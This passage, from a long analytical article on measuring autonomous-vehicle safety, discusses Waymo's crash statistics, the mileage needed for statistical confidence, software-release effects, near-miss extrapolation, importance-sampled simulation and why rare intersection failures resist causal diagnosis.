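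The rule of three is useful for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's fleet had no serious-injury crashes. Waymo's page gives all three cities a 100% reduction, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles than for Atlanta. At benchmark rates, the fleet would have had, on average, about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet that only matched the benchmark would have had none 0.004% of the time in Los Angeles, 3% of the time in Austin and 15% of the time in Atlanta. Atlanta's result comes from only 8.6 million miles and shows very little by itself.

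### Why deaths are still too rare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a significant difference. It includes them in the serious-injury category, partly because a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise look safer than it was.

Under a Poisson model, a fleet with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles should expect 2.96 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of none is 5.2%. Even zero deaths would just miss the usual 5% significance threshold, so a test on deaths would have had no power, however safe the cars were.

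Power rises slowly after that. At 300 million miles, a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 52% chance of a clean record, and even one death would make the result non-significant. Such a study would miss a fivefold improvement about half the time. At 578 million miles, where the test tolerates two deaths, its power is 87%. (These figures use the national death rate. The benchmark for Waymo's own streets may be different.)

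The same calculation gives a much better result for serious injuries. With 58 expected at the benchmark rate, any count of 45 or fewer would be statistically significant. A fleet with half the benchmark rate would pass this test more than 99% of the time, but a fleet with a rate 20% below the benchmark would pass 46% of the time. Waymo's result is clear because the difference is large. A modest difference could easily have gone undetected over the same mileage.

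The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, as Waymo points out in response to the objection that a few hundred million miles is tiny next to the 3 trillion that Americans drive each year. Waymo tested this by taking 34 of its airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varying the size of the human group. Once the human group exceeded 100 million miles, adding more human data barely changed the interval. More human data therefore can't make up for a shortage of robotaxi miles.

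### Do failures come one at a time?

All these numbers depend on the assumption that failures are independent. For deaths this isn't quite true even with human drivers, since one crash can kill several people. There are more serious reasons to doubt the assumption with software.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the inputs that make a program fail often lie close together. A car that drives into such conditions may stay in them for a while and fail repeatedly. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely.

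Clustering weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose failures arrive in independent batches averaging ten failures each. For the same overall failure rate $\lambda$, there are only a tenth as many batches, so the chance of avoiding all of them for $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m/10}$, and the fleet has to drive ten times as far without a failure to support the same claim. One bad map update could cause a batch of crashes this large, while an ordinary pile-up that kills two people increases the required mileage much less.

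In Salako and Zhao's model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous attempt failed. They found that treating attempts as independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. In some scenarios, a record with no failures gives an assessor less confidence than a record with some. A plausible explanation is that an isolated failure followed at once by a success is evidence that failures don't cluster, while a record with no failures contains no evidence about clustering.

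### What a new software release does to old miles

The model also assumes a constant failure rate, which is probably its most important assumption. Koopman's 20-year estimate assumes that updates never add a defect, an assumption he called wildly favourable. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that a system can improve on average while some of its updates make it worse, and that someone extrapolating the trend won't notice a bad update until the next failure.

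The strictest response is to restart the count with every release. Suppose a company releases new software every two months and drives 4 million miles a week, so that each version gets about 35 million miles. Zero deaths in 35 million miles shows only that the death rate is below about 8.6 per 100 million, roughly eight times the human one, and no version would get near 275 million miles. Counting each release separately is feasible for serious injuries, because zero in the same distance would limit the rate to 0.086 per million miles, already well below Waymo's benchmark.

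Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them reduces statistical power and that grouping different versions is ordinary practice in vehicle safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine systems from several manufacturers to estimate the technology's overall effect. Waymo adds that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so fast. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles do date from the first half of 2026, and IIHS reports that Waymo's annual mileage in San Francisco grew from 0.07 million in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

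I find the reply convincing for the question Waymo is asking.

Judging how the service as a whole has affected safety so far requires counting the miles of every release. A passenger deciding whether to ride tonight needs the failure rate of the version now on the car, and the rate pooled across releases is a good estimate of that only if the new version resembles the old ones.

There is some evidence that the safety record has held steady as miles have accumulated. The reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark was 82% at about 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million, so the last 100 million miles must have gone about as well as those before them. But this comparison can reveal changes only in outcomes that are common enough to count. A release three times as dangerous as average would cause about 71 injury crashes in 35 million miles instead of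 24, which would be easy to detect, but it would have a 31% chance of causing no serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

There are also options between pooling everything and pooling nothing. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, faces the problem as an insurer would, needing a price for a city with few miles or none. Jang's Poisson model gives each city and each software version its own effect on the crash rate, and treats every release as a sudden change in the risk. It then combines a city's own record with the average of all cities. In a simplified version, the weight on the city's own record is

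$$Z=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of crashes there and $\tau$ measures how much the cities' true rates differ. If they typically differ by about 20%, a city needs 25 crashes before its own record gets half the weight. With three crashes it gets 11%.

Jang fitted the full model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas over 116 million miles. The model gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so the estimate for any one city depends mostly on data from the others. This partial pooling predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone, and it is sensible on average, but it is risky for an unusual city.

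### Starting with a claim about safety

The difficulty of proving very low failure rates by testing is older than driverless cars. In the early 1990s the software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argued that some systems must be so reliable that nobody could run a failure-free test long enough to confirm it. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Confirming that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or 132 years at 4 million miles a week.

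If anything can reduce the miles needed, it is other evidence, such as a verified design or a simple backup system that can stop the car. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the previous section, can take such evidence into account, and Zhao and colleagues use it to work out how many miles are needed. Their assessor has a confidence $\theta$ that the cars already meet an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that the failure rate is below some limit $p$.

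If there have been no failures, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit. Setting the resulting confidence equal to $c$ and solving for the miles gives, to a very good approximation,

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as the limit, a rate 100 times lower as the goal, and 95% as the required confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million, and one who is 50% sure needs 273 million. The last figure is almost exactly RAND's, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

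The reduction in miles therefore comes entirely from the prior claim, and an assessor who can't defend the 90% figure can't claim the reduction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the figure could be based on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but few such systems exist for driverless cars. However many miles the fleet drives without a failure, the method can't support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the prior claim doesn't specify how likely any lower rate is.

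Under a strong prior claim, one death greatly increases the miles needed. If the assessor above had seen 69 million miles without a death and then one death, the formula for one failure would require about 1.5 billion more miles to restore the same confidence. The rule-of-three arithmetic, extended to one failure, requires 435 million in total. The difference comes from the floor, the lowest rate any real car could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per $10^{15}$ miles. As with the 100 crossings, the worst prior after a failure puts the 90% probability at the floor. With a floor of one death per $10^{11}$ miles, the extra distance would be about 640 million miles.

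### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new release or a new city, which puts a number on how far old miles count. The assessor now adds a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Take 69 million clean miles with the old version and the same 95% target as before:

- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
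- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, or five weeks at 4 million miles a week.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed when it started from zero miles. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version started with 90% prior confidence that it met the goal, while the new version has only the weaker claim that it is no worse than the old one. Someone with separate evidence about the new version should use that too.

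More clean miles with the old version can eventually increase the distance the new one has to drive. An extremely long clean record fits well with the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse, so the assessor who gave that possibility a 20% chance now has to give it more weight.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper by Warwick researchers, uses the same approach for seasons. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter, when 14% of scenarios involve difficult conditions, and will now drive in spring and summer, when 9% do. The assessor is 90% sure that the car will be no worse in the easier season. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are equivalent to only about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raises the confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds less and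 less.

The discount is large because the method always assumes the worst relationship between the seasons that is consistent with the assessor's statements. An assessor with detailed evidence about how the car fails in rain could justify a smaller discount.

Companies can also expand in stages, so that few people are exposed while there is little evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version of this that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor makes a conservative claim only about the next stretch of driving, and each stretch without a failure supports a claim about a longer one. About 0.1 deaths would be expected in a fleet's first 1 million miles even if it were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, but someone still has to accept that risk before there is much evidence about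 it.

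## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

Measuring a car's death rate directly means waiting for enough deaths to occur, so researchers look for evidence they can collect sooner. Some count more frequent events, such as a test driver taking the wheel or two cars nearly colliding, and estimate how many crashes those events imply. Others simulate driving, either making dangerous situations common or recreating crashes that human drivers had. These methods need far fewer road miles than the hundreds of millions in the previous section, but each relies on an assumption where road data is missing.

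### Counting takeovers

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take immediate control for safety (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

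To turn takeovers into a crash rate, we need to know how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. Nobody can observe that, so companies simulate it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulation that starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. The software that was running at the time then continues driving, using the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, Waymo also simulates how that person would have reacted, because a driver behind, for example, would probably have braked. The result therefore depends partly on a model of human behaviour.

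Waymo published an early result of this kind when it was still Google's car project. The table combines the counts in Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) with the mileage for the same period, 424,332, from Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*

| What counts as a failure | Events | Miles per event |
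|---|---|---|
| Any reported disengagement | 341 | 1,240 |
| Test driver took over for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
| Car would have hit something | 13 | 32,600 |
| The same, without traffic cones and other drivers' recklessness | 8 | 53,000 |

The share of takeovers that would have ended in contact also changed over time. Eight of the 13 simulated contacts came in the first 53,000 miles and only five in the next 370,000. Safety takeovers became more frequent over the same period, with 29 of the 69 coming in the last five months. Someone who counted only the takeovers would have concluded that the car was getting worse.

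Takeovers also depend on what the company tells its drivers. Robohub notes that test drivers were told to take the wheel if anything dangerous was happening on the road, even if the car might have coped. This protects bystanders, but it makes a cautious company report more disengagements than a careless one. The reporting rule also left room for interpretation, since it didn't define "safe operation" or say how soon "immediate" was (*Mutual Benefit*, 2024).

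Routes, vehicles and test plans differ as well. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a disengagement rate reflects the testing conditions as much as the system. Between September 2014 and November 2016, Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements in 1,918 miles, all filed as planned tests, and no accidents. Waymo reported 464 disengagements in about 1.06 million miles, and 25 accidents. Across all companies, Banerjee and colleagues counted one accident per 127 disengagements. At that ratio, Waymo would have had about 4 accidents instead of 25.

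California has abandoned the measure. In February 2026, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a Department of Motor Vehicles press release, said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out commercial driving, which makes up most of Waymo's driving. The department adopted new rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

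California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test drivers' takeovers now count only when they respond to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, so precautionary takeovers are excluded. Companies must also report their total mileage, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to drive them away, and hard braking during testing. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

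### Extrapolating from near misses

Traffic researchers call hard braking a surrogate safety measure, meaning that it is easier to observe than a crash and that they expect it to vary with crash risk. The best-known such measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

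A count of near misses isn't a crash rate. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used for things like floods, offers a way to get from one to the other. Researchers choose a threshold $u$, keep only the encounters with a smaller time to collision, and record how far below the threshold each one went. They then fit a curve to these amounts. For a suitable threshold, the share of near misses that go at least $y$ seconds below it is approximately

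$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. Contact means a time to collision of zero, so setting $y=u$ gives the share of near misses that should end in a crash.

Suppose cameras film an intersection for 100 hours and record 200 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, but no crash. If the fit gives $\sigma=0.35$ and $\xi=-0.2$, the share that ends in contact is

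$$\left(1-\frac{0.2\times1.5}{0.35}\right)^{5}=\left(\frac17\right)^5\approx\frac{1}{16{,}800}$$

With 200 near misses, we should expect 0.012 crashes in 100 hours, or about one a year if traffic is the same around the clock. We would have an estimate after four days instead of several years.

But the estimate is fragile, because with only 200 near misses $\sigma$ could well be off by 0.05. If $\sigma$ were 0.40 and the shape $\xi$ stayed the same, the prediction would be 17 crashes a year. If $\sigma$ were 0.30, the prediction would be no crashes, ever, because a negative $\xi$ makes the fitted curve stop at a finite point, which here is exactly contact.

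In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked the method against police records at five signalised intersections in Leeds, UK. They simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times, using a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real driving, and fitted a distribution to the most severe near misses. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the predictions, the result for every intersection fell within the 95% interval for its real crash rate. At the intersection with the most crashes, they predicted 4.25 a year and the police had recorded 2.67.

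This is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test. Each intersection had between one and eight crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. A flat guess of 1.5 crashes a year everywhere would also have scored five out of five, though with a larger average error (0.83 against 0.61). The printed formula also converts the tail probability to a yearly total without multiplying by the number of near misses, which is another reason for caution about the match.

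When Liu, Prato and Markkula pooled the five hours, which should have made the fit more stable, only three of the five predictions fell within the interval. At one intersection the pooled curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of contact, so it predicted no crashes, but the police had recorded two in three years. An older, rule-based traffic model with its default settings did worse, with every prediction either zero or invalid.

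The method is attractive for automated cars because their sensors record every close encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used such recordings to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their estimates are for the roads, but a company could apply the same statistics to its own fleet.

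Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, but some crashes aren't. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that risky states that never turn into conflicts are missing from the tail used for the extrapolation. A car following another very closely at the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, but it would hit the car in front if that car braked hard. Similarly, a car that keeps generous distances from everything it detects could have an excellent near-miss record and still hit an object it fails to detect.

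### Making danger common in simulation

A simulator can produce as many miles as its owner will pay for, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare there as on the road. Importance sampling is a way around this. The tester deliberately makes dangerous situations common, counts the crashes, and then gives each crash a weight to correct for how much more often its situation arose in the test than it would in reality. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate after $n$ test drives is

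$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if drive $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver runs the red light on 1 crossing in 100,000, and the automated car fails to avoid that driver 20% of the time. The true crash rate is then 2 per million crossings. A 20% margin of error requires 96 crashes, which would take about 48 million ordinary simulated crossings. If the simulation instead has a driver run the light on half of all crossings, 1,000 crossings produce about 500 such drivers and 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true rate of red-light running divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is again 2 per million, with a margin of error of about 19%.

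This method can miss dangers that the tester didn't think to make common. Suppose the same car also crashes on 1 in a million ordinary crossings, perhaps because of a fault in its map. The true rate is then 3 per million. But the test includes only about 500 ordinary crossings, so it will almost certainly miss this fault and give an estimate of 2 per million, with a narrow margin of error that excludes the true rate. If a test did catch the fault, that single crash would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate about 670 times too high. Nearly every individual test is therefore wrong, even though the method is unbiased, meaning that the average over a huge number of tests is right.

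The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves. The most complete recent version is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the University of Michigan. It first models ordinary traffic in which drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusts how often they do so until the mix of crashes matches real crash statistics.

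They then score each nearby vehicle at each moment by multiplying the probability of each move it could make by the probability that the move would cause a crash, and adding the results. They raise the probability that the highest-scoring vehicle makes its dangerous moves, and the others drive normally. To get a lap's weight, they divide the real probability of each move by its boosted probability and multiply these ratios over all the lap's time steps.

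The method estimates the chance that a move causes a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It therefore oversamples situations that are dangerous for human drivers, but not necessarily those dangerous only for the software being tested.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. The ordinary simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, though the calibration partly ensures this match. Based on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, which took 936 hours to run, Autoware's estimated rate was about 3,010 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

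I think this shows that the procedure works in practice, but it doesn't test the procedure on a system that rarely crashes. Ordinary simulation would also catch a system that crashes every 330 miles. Importance sampling matters for a system near the human rate, for which ordinary simulation would need about 32 million miles to produce 96 crashes. We have no comparison between the estimate and a real crash record for such a system. The team also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the test excluded perception failures.

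The simulation clearly helped find faults, whether or not its estimated failure rate is accurate. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the problem after hearing about it.

A companion test used chosen scenarios, much like a driving exam. Autoware passed 6 of 14, and hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which someone crossed away from a crosswalk. The team picked the cases to cover a range of difficulty and didn't reweight them to match real streets, so the 79% isn't a real-world failure rate. On a real track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

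Every simulated rate also depends on how realistic the other drivers are, particularly when they behave badly. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far vehicles' acceleration departs from a model's predictions. A normal distribution, the usual choice, understated the frequency of departures beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 70,000 on average, while a power law with one or two parameters came close to the observed frequency. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that drivers in real crashes brake harder and harder as the collision approaches, while drivers in two existing crash generators mostly accelerate.

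The Leeds simulations give an idea of how large the errors can be. The traffic model's near misses were realistic enough to be useful, but its crashes were not. Counting the simulated crashes directly gave none at three of the five intersections and 47,304 a year at another, where the police had recorded 2.67 a year.

### Replaying human crashes

Researchers can take dangerous situations from the crash record instead of inventing them. They reconstruct the vehicles' paths and speeds in a real crash, replace one vehicle with the simulated driving system, and see whether the crash still happens. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a study published in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. The simulated system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the vehicle that initiated them, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond.

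The perfect score for initiating vehicles is not very surprising. People start fatal crashes by doing things like speeding, running red lights and driving drunk, and a system that obeys signals and speed limits won't start those crashes. The 82% is more informative, because in those cases the system had to respond to someone else's mistake.

Neither figure is a crash rate, since the sample contains only drives that ended in a human failure. It can't include crashes that the system would cause and a human driver would not, such as the Tempe death, in which the software kept discarding the pedestrian's track. If a system avoided 90% of the fatal crashes that people have, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would fall to 0.11. But if the system also had a new kind of fatal failure once in 200 million miles, its total would be 0.61, which is 44% below the human rate instead of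 90%.

Waymo later tested its system on more than past crashes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes over 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them conflicts with a pedestrian or cyclist, in which Waymo compared its system with a model of how a driver should respond. Waymo found most of the scenarios by analysing its own driving data, and checked their coverage against the simulated collisions that followed test drivers' takeovers. This sample is much broader, but a pass rate still doesn't measure how often each scenario occurs. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to judge whether a system is ready.

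### Do minor events predict serious ones?

Predicting crashes from takeovers or near misses requires assuming that the ratio of minor to severe events is known and stable. Estimating injuries or deaths from simulated crashes requires the same assumption. The ratio usually comes from human driving, because human drivers have had enough serious crashes for it to be measured.

Waymo's published counts through June 2026 are now large enough to check whether the human ratio holds for its cars. The human column shows the counts expected for drivers at the benchmark rate over the same 271.3 million miles.

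| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag crashes per 100 injury crashes | 44 | 43 |
| Serious crashes per 100 injury crashes | 1.6 | 5.7 |

The ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes is almost the same for Waymo and human drivers, so using the human ratio to predict Waymo's airbag crashes would have given about the right number. Using the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would have given about 10 serious crashes, but Waymo had three. If Waymo's true ratio were the human one, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes among its 183 injury crashes would be about 0.7%.

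That figure is uncertain. If missing police reports would add three more serious crashes, the chance rises to about 10%. Reporting also differs, because Waymo's injury count includes any alleged injury. But the human count already includes an allowance for unreported crashes, and without it the human ratio would be about 8 per 100, further from Waymo's.

Differences in crash type probably explain much of the gap. Among Waymo's injury crashes, 48% are front-to-rear collisions and 8% are collisions between vehicles at intersections, compared with about 17% and 39% for the human benchmark. Rear-end collisions in city traffic tend to be milder than side impacts at intersections, so a fleet that avoids most of those side impacts has fewer serious injuries for each minor one.

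An estimate based on minor crashes could also be too low. In the RAND figures, human drivers have about one death per 174 reported crashes. At that ratio, we would expect 0.2 deaths alongside the 37 mostly minor crashes and incidents that Uber's fleet had before the death in Tempe, with a 19% chance of at least one. The Tempe death is therefore only weak evidence that Uber's fleet had more deaths per crash than human drivers, but nobody could have ruled that out from the minor crashes.

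A company can measure its own ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes instead of assuming it matches the human ratio, but it needs serious crashes to do so. With only three serious crashes, Waymo's ratio could be anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 21.

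## Why are rare failures at intersections hard to trace to a fixed cause?

To lower a failure rate, engineers usually need to know why the cars fail, and for many rare failures at intersections nobody finds a definite cause. The Tempe crash was easier to explain than most, because the NTSB could trace it to design faults in Uber's software. But a car that gets its hundredth crossing wrong may well get the next one right, with the same software and in what looks like the same situation.

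### What the car has to get right

To cross an intersection, a driving system has to identify which of several traffic signals governs its lane and read it. It has to work out who has the right of way, which at a four-way stop depends on who arrived first. It also has to predict what other road users will do, including some it can't see yet.

Hidden traffic is a particular problem in an unprotected left turn, where the car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. If the turn takes five seconds and the oncoming traffic is moving at 40 mph, the car needs about 90 metres of clear view. A truck waiting to turn left from the opposite side can block most of that view.

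Errors at different stages can produce the same visible failure. A car might run a red light because it misread the lamp, obeyed the signal for the next lane, or relied on an outdated map, or because the driver pressed the accelerator. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about cars that ran red lights and broke other traffic laws, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked how the system had classified the signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car had planned to do, and what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel.

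### No crossing happens twice

A failure's cause is hard to find by repeating the crossing because the scene is never exactly the same. Even if we describe a crossing by only ten features, such as light, traffic and road surface, with three possible values each, there are 59,049 different scenes. A car that used the same intersection four times a day would need about 40 years to encounter each scene once, even if no scene repeated.

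Very small differences can also change what happens. A car doing 35 mph and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop. If it is almost exactly that far from the line when the light turns yellow, noticing the yellow one camera frame later can turn a stop into a decision to drive on, because the car travels half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second. Either choice may be safe, but three seconds later the car is either slowing down a few metres short of the line or already in the intersection, where an oncoming driver may be trying to finish a left turn.

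Other people react to what the car does. If it hesitates, the driver opposite may take the gap or a pedestrian may step out, and the car then faces a situation it partly created. Someone who returns the next day at the same hour with the same software can reproduce the road and perhaps the lighting, but not those reactions.

In older driving software, engineers could sometimes find the rule that made the car go, such as a minimum gap in oncoming traffic, and correct it. A learned driving policy doesn't contain such a rule in readable form. Tesla announced in its 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. The behaviour of such a network depends on an enormous number of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a faulty line of code. Engineers can retrain the network on more examples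 like the failure, but this changes weights that also control the car at other intersections, and it can fix the failure without revealing the cause.

The software may also have changed since the last similar failure. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the vehicle software version, the FSD version and the map version at the time of each incident. Two red-light failures six months apart may involve substantially different software, so even a complete explanation of one might not apply to the other.

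### Suspects that are there by chance

Suppose investigators have a video of a failed crossing and five possible causes: low sun, a truck blocking the view, a faded stop line, a nearby cyclist and a wet road. Each is present at 30% of all crossings, independently of the others, and none of them actually affects the car. The chance that a crossing has none of the five is $0.7^5$, or 17%, so at least one will be present at 83% of failures purely by chance, and two or more at 47%.

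With twenty such possible causes, the chance of finding at least one rises to 99.9%. An investigator who finds low sun in one failure has therefore learned almost nothing about whether low sun matters.

Collecting more failures helps, but less than one might expect. A harmless condition with a 30% frequency has about a 5% chance of appearing in six or more of ten failures. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one appears that often is about 21%. Someone who picked out the most frequent condition after watching the ten videos would often have a convincing but false explanation.

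A real cause can also be hard to spot when it is a combination of conditions. Suppose the car fails at 1 in 10 crossings where low sun and a truck occur together, and at no others. About 9% of crossings have both, so the overall failure rate is 0.9%. Yet the car succeeds at 97% of the crossings with low sun, and at 97% of those with a truck, so each condition looks fairly harmless by itself. Ten failures would be enough to reveal the combination, since all ten would have both conditions, but only if somebody had recorded both.

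### What the successful crossings looked like

To tell whether a condition caused a failure or was present by coincidence, we need to know how common that condition is when nothing goes wrong. Public data on automated driving rarely includes this. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analysed about 2,400 crash records that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and July 2024. It sorted the records into four clusters and searched each one for conditions that tend to occur together.

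Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, with the automated vehicle going straight ahead. Most driving happens under these conditions too, so we would expect this even if none of them affected safety. The records contain no uneventful drives for comparison. Palit and colleagues also filled gaps in the numerical data with the most common value, which makes those values look even more common. The patterns they found could help a tester choose scenarios, but they can't show that a condition causes crashes.

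Epidemiologists have the same problem with rare diseases, and their usual solution is the case-control study. They take people who have the disease (the cases), choose a sample of people who don't (the controls), and compare how often each group was exposed to the suspected cause. A company could do the same with crossings. Suppose it has 20 failures and takes a random sample of 80 successful crossings from its logs:

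| | Failed crossings | Sampled successful crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 12 | 24 |
| No low sun | 8 | 56 |

The odds of low sun are 12 to 8 among the failures and 24 to 56 among the successes, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Because failures are rare, this is very close to the ratio of the failure rates, so the car fails about 3.5 times as often in low sun as in other conditions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 9.7, which makes low sun a strong candidate cause but leaves its importance very uncertain.

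The method saves work because the company only has to examine 80 successful crossings instead of hundreds of thousands, but it still needs a fair number of failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a condition that triples the failure rate and is present at 30% of crossings, a study needs about 25 failures, even with unlimited successful crossings for comparison. If it tests five suspected conditions and adjusts for the multiple tests, it needs about 37. At one failure in 10,000 crossings, collecting 37 failures takes about 370,000 crossings, preferably all with the same software.

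Confounding also makes the cause hard to identify. The sun is low when many people are driving to or from work, so failures that seem to come from low sun might come from heavy traffic. The company could choose its controls from the same intersection at the same hour on other days, and cloudy days would then help separate the effect of the sun from that of traffic. But each such adjustment leaves less data to work with, and it corrects only for confounders that somebody thought of.

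### Rerunning the crossing

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Engineers can similarly ask whether a car would have failed at an intersection if, for example, a truck had not been there. They can't observe the answer on the road, so they try to simulate the crossing without the truck.

The simplest method is log replay, in which engineers run the recorded sensor data through the software again. This works well for checking whether a new version recognises a red light that the old version missed, but less well for checking how the crossing would have ended. If the new version brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the car ends up 6 metres behind the position from which its cameras took the recorded pictures, and the recorded traffic does not react to the change. Waymo's simulations of takeovers,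 described earlier, deal with this by modelling how other people would have reacted, so the results depend on that model.

Replay may also not reproduce the failure. Driving software runs many processes at once, and small differences in the order they finish can change what the car does. If the unchanged software handles the recorded scene correctly in replay, the scene doesn't always cause a failure, but the original failure is still unexplained.

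In a full simulation, engineers can rebuild the scene, confirm that the simulated car fails, and then change one factor at a time by removing the truck, raising the sun or drying the road. This method has two problems.

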